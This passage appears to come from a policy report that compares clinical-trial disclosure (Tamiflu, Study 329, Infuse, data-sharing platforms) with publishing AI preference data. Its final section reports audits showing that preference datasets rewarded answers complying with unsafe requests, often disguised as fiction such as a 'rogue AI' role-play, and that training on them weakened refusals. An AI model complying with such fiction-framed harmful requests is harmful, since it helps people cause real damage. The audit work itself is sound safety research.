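| Flu symptoms when taken for prevention | About three fewer cases per 100 people |

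The reviewers needed more than summary results to judge whether Tamiflu reduced pneumonia. A table of outcomes would have shown fewer cases with the drug, but not how doctors had diagnosed them. No trial had defined pneumonia, and no Tamiflu treatment trial reported cases confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed form for recording pneumonia, the benefit was not statistically significant.

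Defenders of Tamiflu objected that the review had pooled people who had flu with people who only had similar symptoms. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson and colleagues, 2015) used individual participant data from Roche, which also funded the work, and focused on patients with confirmed infections. In that group, 0.6% of treated patients went into hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo. Symptoms eased about 25 hours sooner with treatment, compared with the 17 hours Jefferson and colleagues found.

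Both choices are defensible, because doctors want to know how well a flu drug works against flu but often prescribe it without a test. Trials also identified some infections by a rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer patients on Tamiflu had such a rise. If Tamiflu reduced the antibody rise, using it to select infected patients would make the two groups less comparable. A later review by Hanula and colleagues (2023) also looked only at outpatients with confirmed flu and found no significant reduction in hospital admissions, which supports the Cochrane group on this point.

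Other defenders relied on evidence from outside the trials. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* concluded that observational studies consistently suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients who take the drug, and recommended stockpiling it for severe cases. Such studies can mislead, because patients who get the drug may differ from those who don't. But the trials mostly enrolled people with mild illness, so they could not settle whether the drug prevents deaths in severe cases either.

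Official responses also varied. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend both drugs, according to Oxford University's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. In October 2014, Jefferson complained that EMA had taken no action, although his group believed the study reports EMA held did not support some of Tamiflu's approved uses. In 2017, the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu from the core to the complementary section of its essential medicines list.

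### Study 329

New York sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2004 over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil or Seroxat. Study 329 compared the drug with placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with depression. The 2001 article on the trial called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

In June 2013, researchers who wanted to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it would publish a new version of the article on Study 329. GSK did not offer to, and defended the article as its authors' honest view. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reanalysed the trial.

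They first tested whether paroxetine worked, following the original protocol. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant and was well below the four points the protocol treated as meaningful. None of the outcomes named in the protocol showed a significant benefit.

The article had reported significant results on four other measures, none of which appeared in any version of the protocol. According to the company's study report, staff had included them in an analysis plan before they knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues asked GSK for that plan several times but never received it.

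The team's calculations matched those in the study report, so the report and its protocol were enough to check whether the drug worked. GSK had already put both on its website. Its legal settlement had required it to post trial results, and *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used those results to analyse GSK's published and unpublished trials together.

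Checking side effects took much more work. The table compares three counts from the same trial, which had 93 patients on paroxetine and 87 on placebo.

| | 2001 article | Company's study report | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Side effects, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2, one of them uncertain |

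Several choices explain these differences. The article left out side effects that occurred in fewer than 5% of patients. The company's coding system classed suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The article also combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in all three groups, and this hid the difference in psychiatric problems between the groups. The reanalysis counted some events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs and that the company had assigned to a later phase.

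An appendix to the study report listed each patient's side effects in the doctors' own words, next to the company's codes. Le Noury and colleagues recoded those words with a standard medical dictionary, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. They counted 103 psychiatric side effects with paroxetine and 24 with placebo.

They could do this only because the company had kept the doctors' wording. Outsiders could check a developer's preference labels in the same way if they had the raters' written reasons and original scores.

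The team also wanted the case report forms, on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress. GSK eventually provided all 275, about 77,000 pages, through a remote connection that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Examining a third of the forms took about 1,000 hours, and those forms were missing at least 1,000 pages.

Zarin and Tse say these forms allowed the researchers to reclassify side effects. The forms for 31 paroxetine patients recorded 159 side effects, of which the study report listed only 136. But the count of 11 patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour came from the study report and its appendices. Under Policy 0070, EMA does not routinely publish the appendices that list each patient's side effects, so a similar reanalysis would still need a special request.

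### Objections to the paroxetine reanalysis

Nine of the 22 original authors rejected the reanalysis, as Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) reported. They disputed its treatment of side effects and said the word "misreported" was "pejorative and wrong" by both the standards of the time and current ones.

Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could reach different counts. They name three patients whose classification as suicidal or self-injurious was open to argument. They ran no statistical tests on side effects because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results. They checked the forms of patients who had left the trial or become suicidal, not a random sample. Two members of the team had worked for people suing GSK. The team coded blind and published its data so that others could check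 the work, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

These objections mostly concern side effects. The finding that paroxetine failed on the protocol's outcomes is more secure, because the company's study report contains the same numbers. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that an FDA reviewer had reached the same conclusion in 2002 and called the study a "failed trial".

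In the same year, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, a use the FDA had not approved. Publishing the reviewer's assessment then could have influenced those decisions. By 2015 it was too late, because regulators had barred the drug for under-18s years before 2010 (Newman, 2010, *The rules of retraction*). GSK told Quartz that the reanalysis did not affect patient safety because the risk of suicidal behaviour was already widely known (*Science said a popular antidepressant was safe for teens*).

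Lawsuits revealed information that no layer of trial data contains. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents released in one case showed that a writer at a medical communications company wrote every draft of the article from a summary of the study report. The original authors deny that it was ghostwritten. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents.

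The journal has not retracted the article, which other papers had cited 451 times by October 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal added a formal warning in September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal's review was still open then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

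### The bone-growth protein

Medtronic, a medical device company, sells rhBMP-2 (brand name Infuse), a protein that helps bones fuse after spinal surgery and spares patients an operation to take bone from their hip. Early company-funded articles on 780 patients reported no side effects from the protein. In 2011, Carragee and colleagues compared the articles with FDA documents and other sources, and estimated that 10% to 50% of patients had side effects, depending on the type of surgery.

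A US Senate committee began investigating Medtronic that summer. The company then agreed to give Yale University its individual participant data and paid for an independent review. Yale's Open Data Access project, known as YODA, chose two teams to analyse the same data separately, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Both published their results in 2013.

The teams agreed that the protein had little or no advantage for patients over a bone graft. Simmonds and colleagues, in York, found that the protein made successful fusion 12% more likely, but that the improvement in disability two years later was too small to matter to patients. Fu and colleagues, in Oregon, found the two treatments similarly effective and concluded that the early articles had misrepresented both benefits and harms.

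The two teams differed on cancer risk. The Oregon team estimated that patients who received the protein had about 3.5 times the risk at two years, with a range of uncertainty that did not include equal risk. The York team estimated about twice the risk and could not rule out chance. Very few patients in either group developed cancer, so the result could easily change depending on which trials and follow-up periods a team included. If only one team had analyzed the data, readers would have seen only one of these estimates and might have taken it as settled.

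The teams needed individual participant data to apply the same definitions and time points across trials and to count side effects that the articles had omitted. But the first strong evidence of a problem came from documents the FDA had already made public. Medtronic kept its approval and continued to sell Infuse.

AI developers could copy the practice of commissioning two teams. If they gave both teams the same preference pairs and asked whether raters rewarded flattery, any disagreement would show how much the answer depended on the researchers' methods.

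### How much the public sources leave out

Researchers chose Study 329 and the bone-growth trials because they already suspected a problem, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical trial. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2013), by Wieseler and colleagues at IQWiG, is better evidence. They checked how completely each source reported the outcomes that matter to patients, such as symptoms, deaths and side effects, in 101 trials for which companies had given the institute full study reports.

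The study reports gave complete information on 86% of these outcomes, compared with 39% for journal articles and registry entries combined. The difference was large for both benefits and side effects. The study reports were weaker on quality of life, with complete information on 57% of those outcomes.

The sample includes only trials whose sponsors agreed to hand over the reports. Companies with more to hide may have refused, so the true gap could be larger. Incomplete accounts of outcomes kept readers from checking the published conclusions, but those conclusions may still have been right.

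Short public summaries can also reveal harms that journal articles omit. Hughes, Cohen and Jaggi (2014) compared the two for 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. According to Le Noury and colleagues, the articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths (62%) and eight of the 15 suicides that appeared in the summaries.

### Who released the records

| Case | Most detailed layer behind the main finding | Who released it | Why |
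|---|---|---|---|
| 12 antidepressants, 2008 | FDA's reviews of the trials | FDA | Routine publication and information requests |
| Reboxetine, 2010 | Clinical study reports | Pfizer | Public criticism by IQWiG |
| Bone-growth protein, 2013 | Individual participant data | Medtronic | Consent, after criticism and during a Senate inquiry |
| IQWiG's 101 trials, 2013 | Clinical study reports | Companies | Requests from IQWiG |
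| Tamiflu, 2014 | Clinical study reports | EMA, GSK and Roche | Right to documents, then consent under pressure |
| Study 329, benefits | Study report with protocol | GSK | Legal settlement and later publication by the company |
| Study 329, side effects | Lists of each patient's side effects, and some case report forms | GSK | Publication of the lists, and negotiated access to the forms |

General publication rules directly contributed to only some of these findings. FDA's practice of posting its reviews helped Turner and colleagues, and the EU's right of access to documents helped the Tamiflu reviewers get started. EMA had not yet published anything under Policy 0070 when these studies appeared. The cases support publication because they show what the records contained. They do not show that routine publication leads people to read the records, because each team had a particular question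 and several spent years on it.

Regulators seldom withdrew an approval afterwards. They had already seen much of the evidence, and a drug with a small benefit can still meet their standard for approval. The new findings may also have been less serious than the researchers believed. Unlike the regulators, IQWiG assessed whether reboxetine helped patients enough to justify paying for it, and German insurers acted on its conclusion.

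Regulators would also learn from outsiders' findings about preference data, because no agency routinely receives the records. The trial cases also suggest that outsiders would not always need the full set of preference pairs. Turner and colleagues used a list of trials and their main results to expose a bias across 12 drugs, and Study 329's protocol was enough to show that the study's positive results came from outcomes that the protocol had not specified. An outsider with dated annotator guidelines and a list of a developer's datasets could make similar comparisons, if the developer had recorded its intentions before it saw how the model turned out.

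## How often shared trial data are used, and whether reporting improved

The researchers who reanalysed the Tamiflu trials and Study 329 already suspected a problem and spent years investigating it. Most shared trial data get far less attention. Researchers can now apply for data from thousands of trials, but they have requested data from only some of them, and seldom to check the original results. Disclosure could still have improved reporting if companies became more careful once they knew someone might check.

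### Requests, approvals and publications

Companies mostly share individual participant data through platforms that release it to approved researchers. The largest is Vivli. The other main ones are ClinicalStudyDataRequest, which several drug companies use together, and Yale's YODA project, which mostly handles Johnson & Johnson trials.

Navar and colleagues at the Duke Clinical Research Institute made an early count of how often researchers requested trial data from three platforms, ClinicalStudyDataRequest, YODA and SOAR. The institute summarised the results in *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2016). Researchers had requested 505 (15.5%) of the 3,255 trials available. Of 234 proposals, 113 had reached a signed agreement and one had led to a publication. The institute's director blamed "a failure to get the word out".

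Use has grown since then. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) described the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. Later figures come from ClinicalStudyDataRequest's *Metrics* web page (2024), an interview with YODA's partners in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), and Vivli (2026).

| Platform and date | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Published |
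|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three platforms, 2016 study | 3,255 | 234 | 113 with signed agreements | 1 project |
| YODA (Johnson & Johnson), August 2018 | 270 | 100 | 90 | 12 articles |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest, April 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 projects |
| YODA, January 2025 | Not given | Not given | 431 | 157 articles |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 articles |

These figures don't give a simple success rate, because one project can produce several articles and recent projects have had little time to produce any. An older estimate in *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* was that 6.5% of Vivli requests led to a publication. Vivli now counts 29 articles for every 100 requests. Much of the early disappointment probably came from counting publications before projects had had time to produce them.

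Platforms turn down relatively few requests. Researchers have withdrawn 865 requests to Vivli, about three times as many as Vivli has denied. YODA had not rejected any of its first 100 requests, but researchers had abandoned 19 of the 82 projects that received data because they ran out of time or lacked the statistical skill to work on the secure system. In the 2016 study, 68% of the projects had no direct funding. YODA's co-director told Clinical Leader that many early users treated the data as an "extra" project.

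Even a famous dataset can go largely unused. After two teams reanalysed the trial data on Medtronic's bone-growth protein in 2013, YODA offered the same data to anyone with a suitable proposal. Ross and colleagues report that four groups applied and two finished. Nobody applied after January 2014, and Medtronic stopped offering the data in 2015.

### Most projects ask new questions

Of the 113 projects in the 2016 study, five (4%) aimed to confirm a trial's main result. Fifty further analyzed the treatment's effect, such as whether it worked better in some patients, and 31 studied the disease itself or tried to predict who would respond. The share was even lower at a repository run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), where two of 172 requests between 2000 and 2016 were to reproduce a result, according to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*.

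YODA's figure is much higher, at 24 of its first 100 requests, but applicants could list several purposes. Of the same 100 requests, 57 were for new research on benefits or harms and 45 were for combining trials. Applicants also often don't carry out their stated aims. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, identified 88 publications based on data from the three main platforms and found only three reanalyses among them. One was the new version of Study 329. Another suggested that the original article on TORCH, a trial in chronic lung disease, had overestimated the treatment's effect. The third confirmed the results of SMART-AF, a heart trial.

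The other 85 publications were also valuable. For example, a review of a tuberculosis drug for the World Health Organization used data from YODA, and another project compared shorter and longer courses of antibiotics for men with urinary infections. Patients benefit from such work whether or not the original articles were accurate. But it does little to hold a company accountable, and accountability is the main reason people give for publishing preference data.

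### Getting data, reproducing results and changing conclusions

Reanalyses could be rare because few people attempt them or because few attempts succeed. To find out, two groups of researchers chose sets of trials they had no particular reason to doubt, requested the data and repeated the main analyses.

In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) requested data from all 37 eligible trials submitted to *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* after those journals began to require data sharing. Nineteen teams sent data, typically within four days, but two of the datasets were too poorly labelled to use. Nine of the other teams stopped answering or never replied, and six refused. None of them mentioned patients' privacy as a reason.

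Naudet and colleagues reanalyzed the 17 usable datasets using the methods described in each article. They fully reproduced 14 results and found errors in two more that did not change the conclusions. They could not check the last one because the article did not describe its methods fully enough.

Siebert and colleagues identified 292 main studies that had supported European approvals of new medicines between 2017 and 2019. They chose 62 at random and asked the 40 sponsors for participant data. They received data for ten of the 62 studies, after a median wait of 253 days.

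One researcher then analysed each trial from its protocol, without seeing the published results or the company's study report. For five trials this was enough to reach the original conclusions. For the other five, the researcher first had to consult the company's statistical plan and correct differences in method. All ten conclusions held, and none of the sponsors had changed the main outcome.

| | Trials chosen | Usable data obtained | Main results reproduced | Conclusions changed |
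|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 | 17 | 14 | 0 |
| Siebert and colleagues | 62 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Siebert and colleagues report reproducing 16% of trials, but they counted the 52 missing datasets as failures, so that figure mainly measures access to the data. The two groups were able to check 26 trials and found no wrong conclusions.

This is reassuring, but 26 trials is a small sample. Even if one trial in nine had a wrong conclusion, all 26 would be sound about one time in 20. The teams that shared their data may also have been the ones most confident in their results. Siebert and colleagues mention a survey in which 97% of trial researchers were willing to share data for an analysis that combined several trials, but only 73% were willing to share it for a reanalysis of their own trial.

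The checks were also narrow, since both groups recalculated the main outcome from a finished dataset. Naudet and colleagues note that their data had reached a "mature analytical stage", so the checks would not have revealed mistakes made while preparing the dataset. Recalculating the figures in the Study 329 article would also have missed that trial's main problems.

Siebert and colleagues found one article that presented its results too favourably. The protocol for a trial of the antidepressant esketamine allowed a formal test of the lower dose only if the higher dose worked. The higher dose did not show a significant benefit, but the article highlighted the result for the lower one. A reader would need the protocol, but not the patients' records, to notice this.

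Anonymisation prevented other checks. In two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the company had deleted patients' body weight before sharing the data, so the researchers had to drop their planned reanalysis of weight loss.

An older survey by Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) examined published reanalyses rather than randomly chosen trials. Siebert and colleagues cite it as evidence that few reanalyses existed and that entirely independent researchers had carried out only a minority of them. Published reanalyses are a poor guide to how often trials are wrong, partly because journals may prefer surprising results. Two of the three published reanalyses that Siebert and colleagues found on the platforms disagreed with the original article, compared with none of the 26 trials in the two surveys.

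### Promises to share

Siebert and colleagues could not obtain data from 52 trials, 40 of which came from companies with a data-sharing policy. The most common reason for not sharing, which applied to 13 trials, was that a later phase of the trial was still running. Confidentiality was the reason for nine and privacy for one. Pfizer judged that one request had too little scientific merit and refused it, although a journal had already peer-reviewed the research plan.

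Requests succeed more often when a platform already lists the trial. In a parallel study, the same group chose 62 trials from the main platforms and, by the time of writing, had received agreement to share data from 90% of them. The low success rate for approved medicines therefore probably has more to do with which trials companies choose to list than with how platforms treat applicants.

In 2016 the committee of journal editors whose rule had made trial registration common also proposed requiring authors to share participant data within six months of publication. It dropped that proposal in 2017 and asked only for a statement of whether and how they would share. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before that policy with 65 from after it and found no association between the policy and actual sharing. A law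 that only made AI developers state their plans for sharing preference data would probably do as little to increase sharing.

### What it costs to prepare the data

Someone has to remove identifying details, convert old files and explain what each field means before outsiders can use trial data. One team asked Naudet and colleagues for £607 to prepare the data from two trials. When a researcher asked YODA for all 123 trials it then listed, Ross and colleagues estimated that preparing them would take more than six months, and the researcher settled for those that were ready.

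Johnson & Johnson limits the work of preparing trial data by doing most of it only after someone asks. By August 2018, researchers had requested data from 68% of the trials on its list, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared data in advance. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Johnson & Johnson added some trials to the list only when a researcher wanted them. But preparing data on request clearly avoids a lot of wasted effort.

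A common format also saves time. Johnson & Johnson was routinely using one by 2003. Medtronic's trials had no consistent format, so both the company and the researchers had to rework the files.

Companies have paid for all of YODA's work, and researchers pay no fee. Smaller companies and universities might struggle to fund data sharing this way. For the four proposals from 2021 with a complete timeline in *Metrics*, researchers waited an average of 5.5 months between submitting a proposal and getting access to the data.

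Preference data should take less work to format, because developers have already formatted the pairs consistently for training. Redaction would probably take the most work. A developer could publish a list of its datasets with summary statistics and redact a dataset only when someone requested it. This would work only if the developer could not refuse inconvenient requests.

### Heart trials before and after registration

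Outsiders don't have to open a dataset for disclosure to affect what a company reports, since registration already commits researchers to a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large NHLBI-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

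The best evidence in the study that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome but did not present it as the main finding. Without a public commitment, the researchers might have done so, and the success rate might then have looked much like the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin tested other explanations for why later trials looked less successful. Tougher comparison treatments did not explain the change, since 64% of later trials used a placebo, compared with 60% of earlier ones. Hidden negative results could not explain it either, because they would make trials look more successful. But they could not rule out that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add. NHLBI had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

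A more serious problem is that all the trials in this sample from after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the decline equally well, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show that registration caused it.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials are listed as first funded before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, so registration can't have influenced how researchers originally designed those trials. It could still have limited how they reported the results.

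### Newer antidepressants

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 comparison of FDA files with journal articles. They examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, after trial registration had become normal.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
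| Trials FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Share of those that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Average effect in FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The number of trials for the older drugs differs by one from the number in the 2008 article. Effects are again in standard deviations. When Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared.

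More than half of the newer trials with unfavourable results were still unreported or reported misleadingly. Six were never published in a journal, including five of the seven trials of vilazodone. Two trials of desvenlafaxine had each failed, but an article pooled them, used a different method to account for patients who had dropped out, and presented a positive result.

In the article's list of trials, none of the six unpublished trials has a registry number. All 22 trials with a number were published in journals, although two appeared only in the misleading pooled article. This comparison within one group of drugs is better evidence about registration than a comparison between decades, but it doesn't prove that registration led to publication. The unregistered trials may have been older, and five of them tested the same drug, vilazodone.

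Turner and colleagues think policy changes probably played a major part in the improvement, but they note that antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity. That pressure might have led companies to report more honestly even without new rules. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials are harder to leave unpublished. The study did not examine side effects.

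### Why comparisons over time mislead

Trial registration and the speed of reporting have also improved. According to *Registration of published randomized trials*, the share of published trials that had been registered rose from about 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that the median time to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020.

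The second figure partly reflects when the researchers looked. The median includes only trials with posted results, and the slowest trials from 2020 may not have posted theirs yet, which would make the figure look better than it should.

A comparison over time could give better evidence of cause if it included trials that the rule did not affect. If reporting improved just as much in trials outside the 2007 US results law as in those it covered, the law probably wasn't responsible. Randomly assigning which trials had to follow a rule would give stronger evidence still. In *Use of an Open Science Checklist and Reproducibility of Findings*, Dewi, Rethlefsen and colleagues describe a randomised trial at *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open* that tests whether adding an open science checklist to peer review makes the findings in submitted manuscripts easier to reproduce. Nobody has run a comparable experiment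 on compulsory data release.

### Can a few checks be enough?

One could read the usage figures as evidence that participant data have little value for accountability. Hardly anyone uses them to check the original results, the checks of ordinary trials have found no wrong conclusions, and companies spend months preparing files that may go unused. On this view, AI developers should not have to do similar work for preference data.

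Alternatively, a few checks may be enough, because companies behave better when they know someone could look. Similarly, most taxpayers never face an audit, but the possibility discourages some from cheating.

Whether data sharing deters companies from distorting trial results depends on the chance of exposure and its consequences. In an invented example, 5% of trials attract someone who wants to check them, 16% of those people get the data (the rate at which Siebert and colleagues got it), and half of the people with data would notice a distortion. The chance of exposure is then $0.05 \times 0.16 \times 0.5$, or 0.4%. A company that cared only about money would be deterred only if exposure cost it more than 250 times what it gained from the distortion. If everyone who asked received the data, the chance would rise to 2.5% and the loss needed to deter the company would fall to 40 times the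 gain.

Whether researchers can get the data therefore matters more than how many want it. If companies can choose who checks them, those with the most to hide can further reduce their risk of being caught by refusing access. Under the voluntary system that Siebert and colleagues tested, the possibility of sharing participant data was probably a weak deterrent to misreporting.

The consequences of exposure have often been mild as well, as with the article on Study 329, which the journal has not retracted.

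Registration is more likely than data sharing to deter misreporting. Anyone can compare an article with its registry entry in a few minutes, without asking the company, so a company has to assume that a critic will. Kaplan and Irvin found improvements that followed rules on registration and summary results, and so did Turner and colleagues. There is no similar evidence that sharing participant data changed how companies report.

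This favours starting with the parts of preference data that are easier to publish, such as dated annotator guidelines and a list of datasets. Publishing individual preference pairs would be less of a deterrent if problems in them are as hard to see as the hidden side effects that Ye and colleagues asked researchers to find.

Better evidence could distinguish between the two readings. The first step would be to obtain complete data for a random sample of trials, including those whose sponsors would prefer to refuse. If auditors found many wrong conclusions, the low-value reading would be mistaken, and the threat of a check would not be preventing them either. If they found almost none, both readings would still be possible, because reporting might have been good even without deterrence.

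To tell these apart, a regulator could randomly choose some sponsors before their trials begin and tell them that outsiders will receive all their data. If those sponsors then followed their protocols more closely than the others, the prospect of being checked would be useful even if nobody opened most of the files. The regulator could compare that benefit with the cost of preparing the data.

There are too few large AI developers to divide into two groups for comparison, but each buys many preference datasets. An agency could pick some of these datasets at random and tell the developer before labelling starts that outsiders will see them. It could then test whether the labels in those datasets followed the written guidelines more closely than those in the rest.

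## What outsiders have found in published preference data

Researchers have audited several preference datasets that developers and academics chose to publish. In some, raters had rewarded unsafe answers, and models trained on one dataset picked up odd habits that nobody had thought to test for. Predicting a finished model's values from the data alone has proved much harder than finding these problems. The strongest evidence came from retraining models, which requires more than the preference pairs.

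### What raters rewarded

*Value Imprint*, an early audit published by Obi and colleagues in 2024, used a fixed list of human values to classify the contents of three public datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Values related to knowledge and information were the most common, while justice and human or animal rights were among the rarest. These counts show how often each value appears, but not how much it influenced the raters' choices.

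*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which applies written principles to make choices. It starts from choices already made and looks for readable principles that would explain them. AI annotators then test how well the principles fit those choices.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, examined seven datasets without specifying in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other for each pair of answers. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The team estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

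Preferences often differed between datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, so they may be training their models on contradictory preferences.

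HH-RLHF's raters also gave a 14-point penalty to answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They may only have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model trained on their choices could learn to always sound confident.

Patterns in preference data are easy to misread. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it had little to do with the question. A general dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

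Some raters in that dataset had written down reasons for their choices. An AI judge matched 60% of these reasons to at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random. The features also predicted raters' choices better than guessing, but with only about two thirds of the improvement that a full reward model achieved.

To test whether the unsafe votes mattered, the team trained a small reward model on LMArena data, then trained another after reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal pattern most strongly. Accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. This shows that a few bad labels can distort a reward model, though the team did not train an assistant with it.

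Community Alignment also has a code for each rater, so the team could distinguish differences between raters from noise. Raters generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

### How Goodfire searched Dolci

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, published the most thorough audit, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, in June 2026. It mostly concerns Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. In most of these pairs, the answer marked as preferred is simply the one from the larger of two models.

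Goodfire also used a sparse autoencoder, but applied it to the internal activity of a model that was about to be trained on the data. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained on Dolci's sample answers. Many of the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features were very narrow, so the researchers grouped features that tended to occur together, which left 814 concepts.

They next sorted the pairs into 512 groups by which concepts appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. If they had sorted by the differences between chosen and rejected answers, they would only have rediscovered those differences.

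Within each pair, a concept gets a score $u$ between −1 and 1. It is positive if more of the concept's features show up in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. The researchers then compared the average score inside a group with the average in all other groups:

$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

In an invented example, the concept of refusal averages −0.12 among pairs about dangerous requests and −0.02 elsewhere. The difference is −0.10, so training on that group should make the model refuse dangerous requests less. Subtracting the outside average removes tendencies found across the dataset. If chosen answers are usually longer, they will contain more features of every kind. Goodfire kept only patterns that appeared in both halves of the data.

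A second search grouped the prompts by kind of request and compared the chosen and rejected answers in each group. It was better suited to finding rare preferences, since a group often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. Predictions from the first search explained about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed ($R^2 = 0.9$), and those from the second explained 58%. But the test prompts came from Dolci, and the researchers used the same features to measure both the predictions and the results. This made the test easier than predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar questions.

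### Weaker refusals

The search found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests were disguised as fiction. One cast the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asked it to find a drug dealer.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the research, shows the effect on a trained model. When a user who claimed to be writing a thriller asked about illegally converting a pistol to fire automatically, the model refused before preference training and tried to help afterwards.

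Goodfire measured the change in four models. The safety score in the table averages five benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests models on harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous. Higher is better for both measures.

| Model | Measure | Before preference training | After | After, with 5% of pairs removed | After, with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
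| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety score | 84.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Safety score | 87.4 | 83.0 | 90.2 | 94.7 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Safety score | 90.4 | 81.5 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Safety score | 91.1 | 77.5 | 91.7 | 95.7 |
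| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

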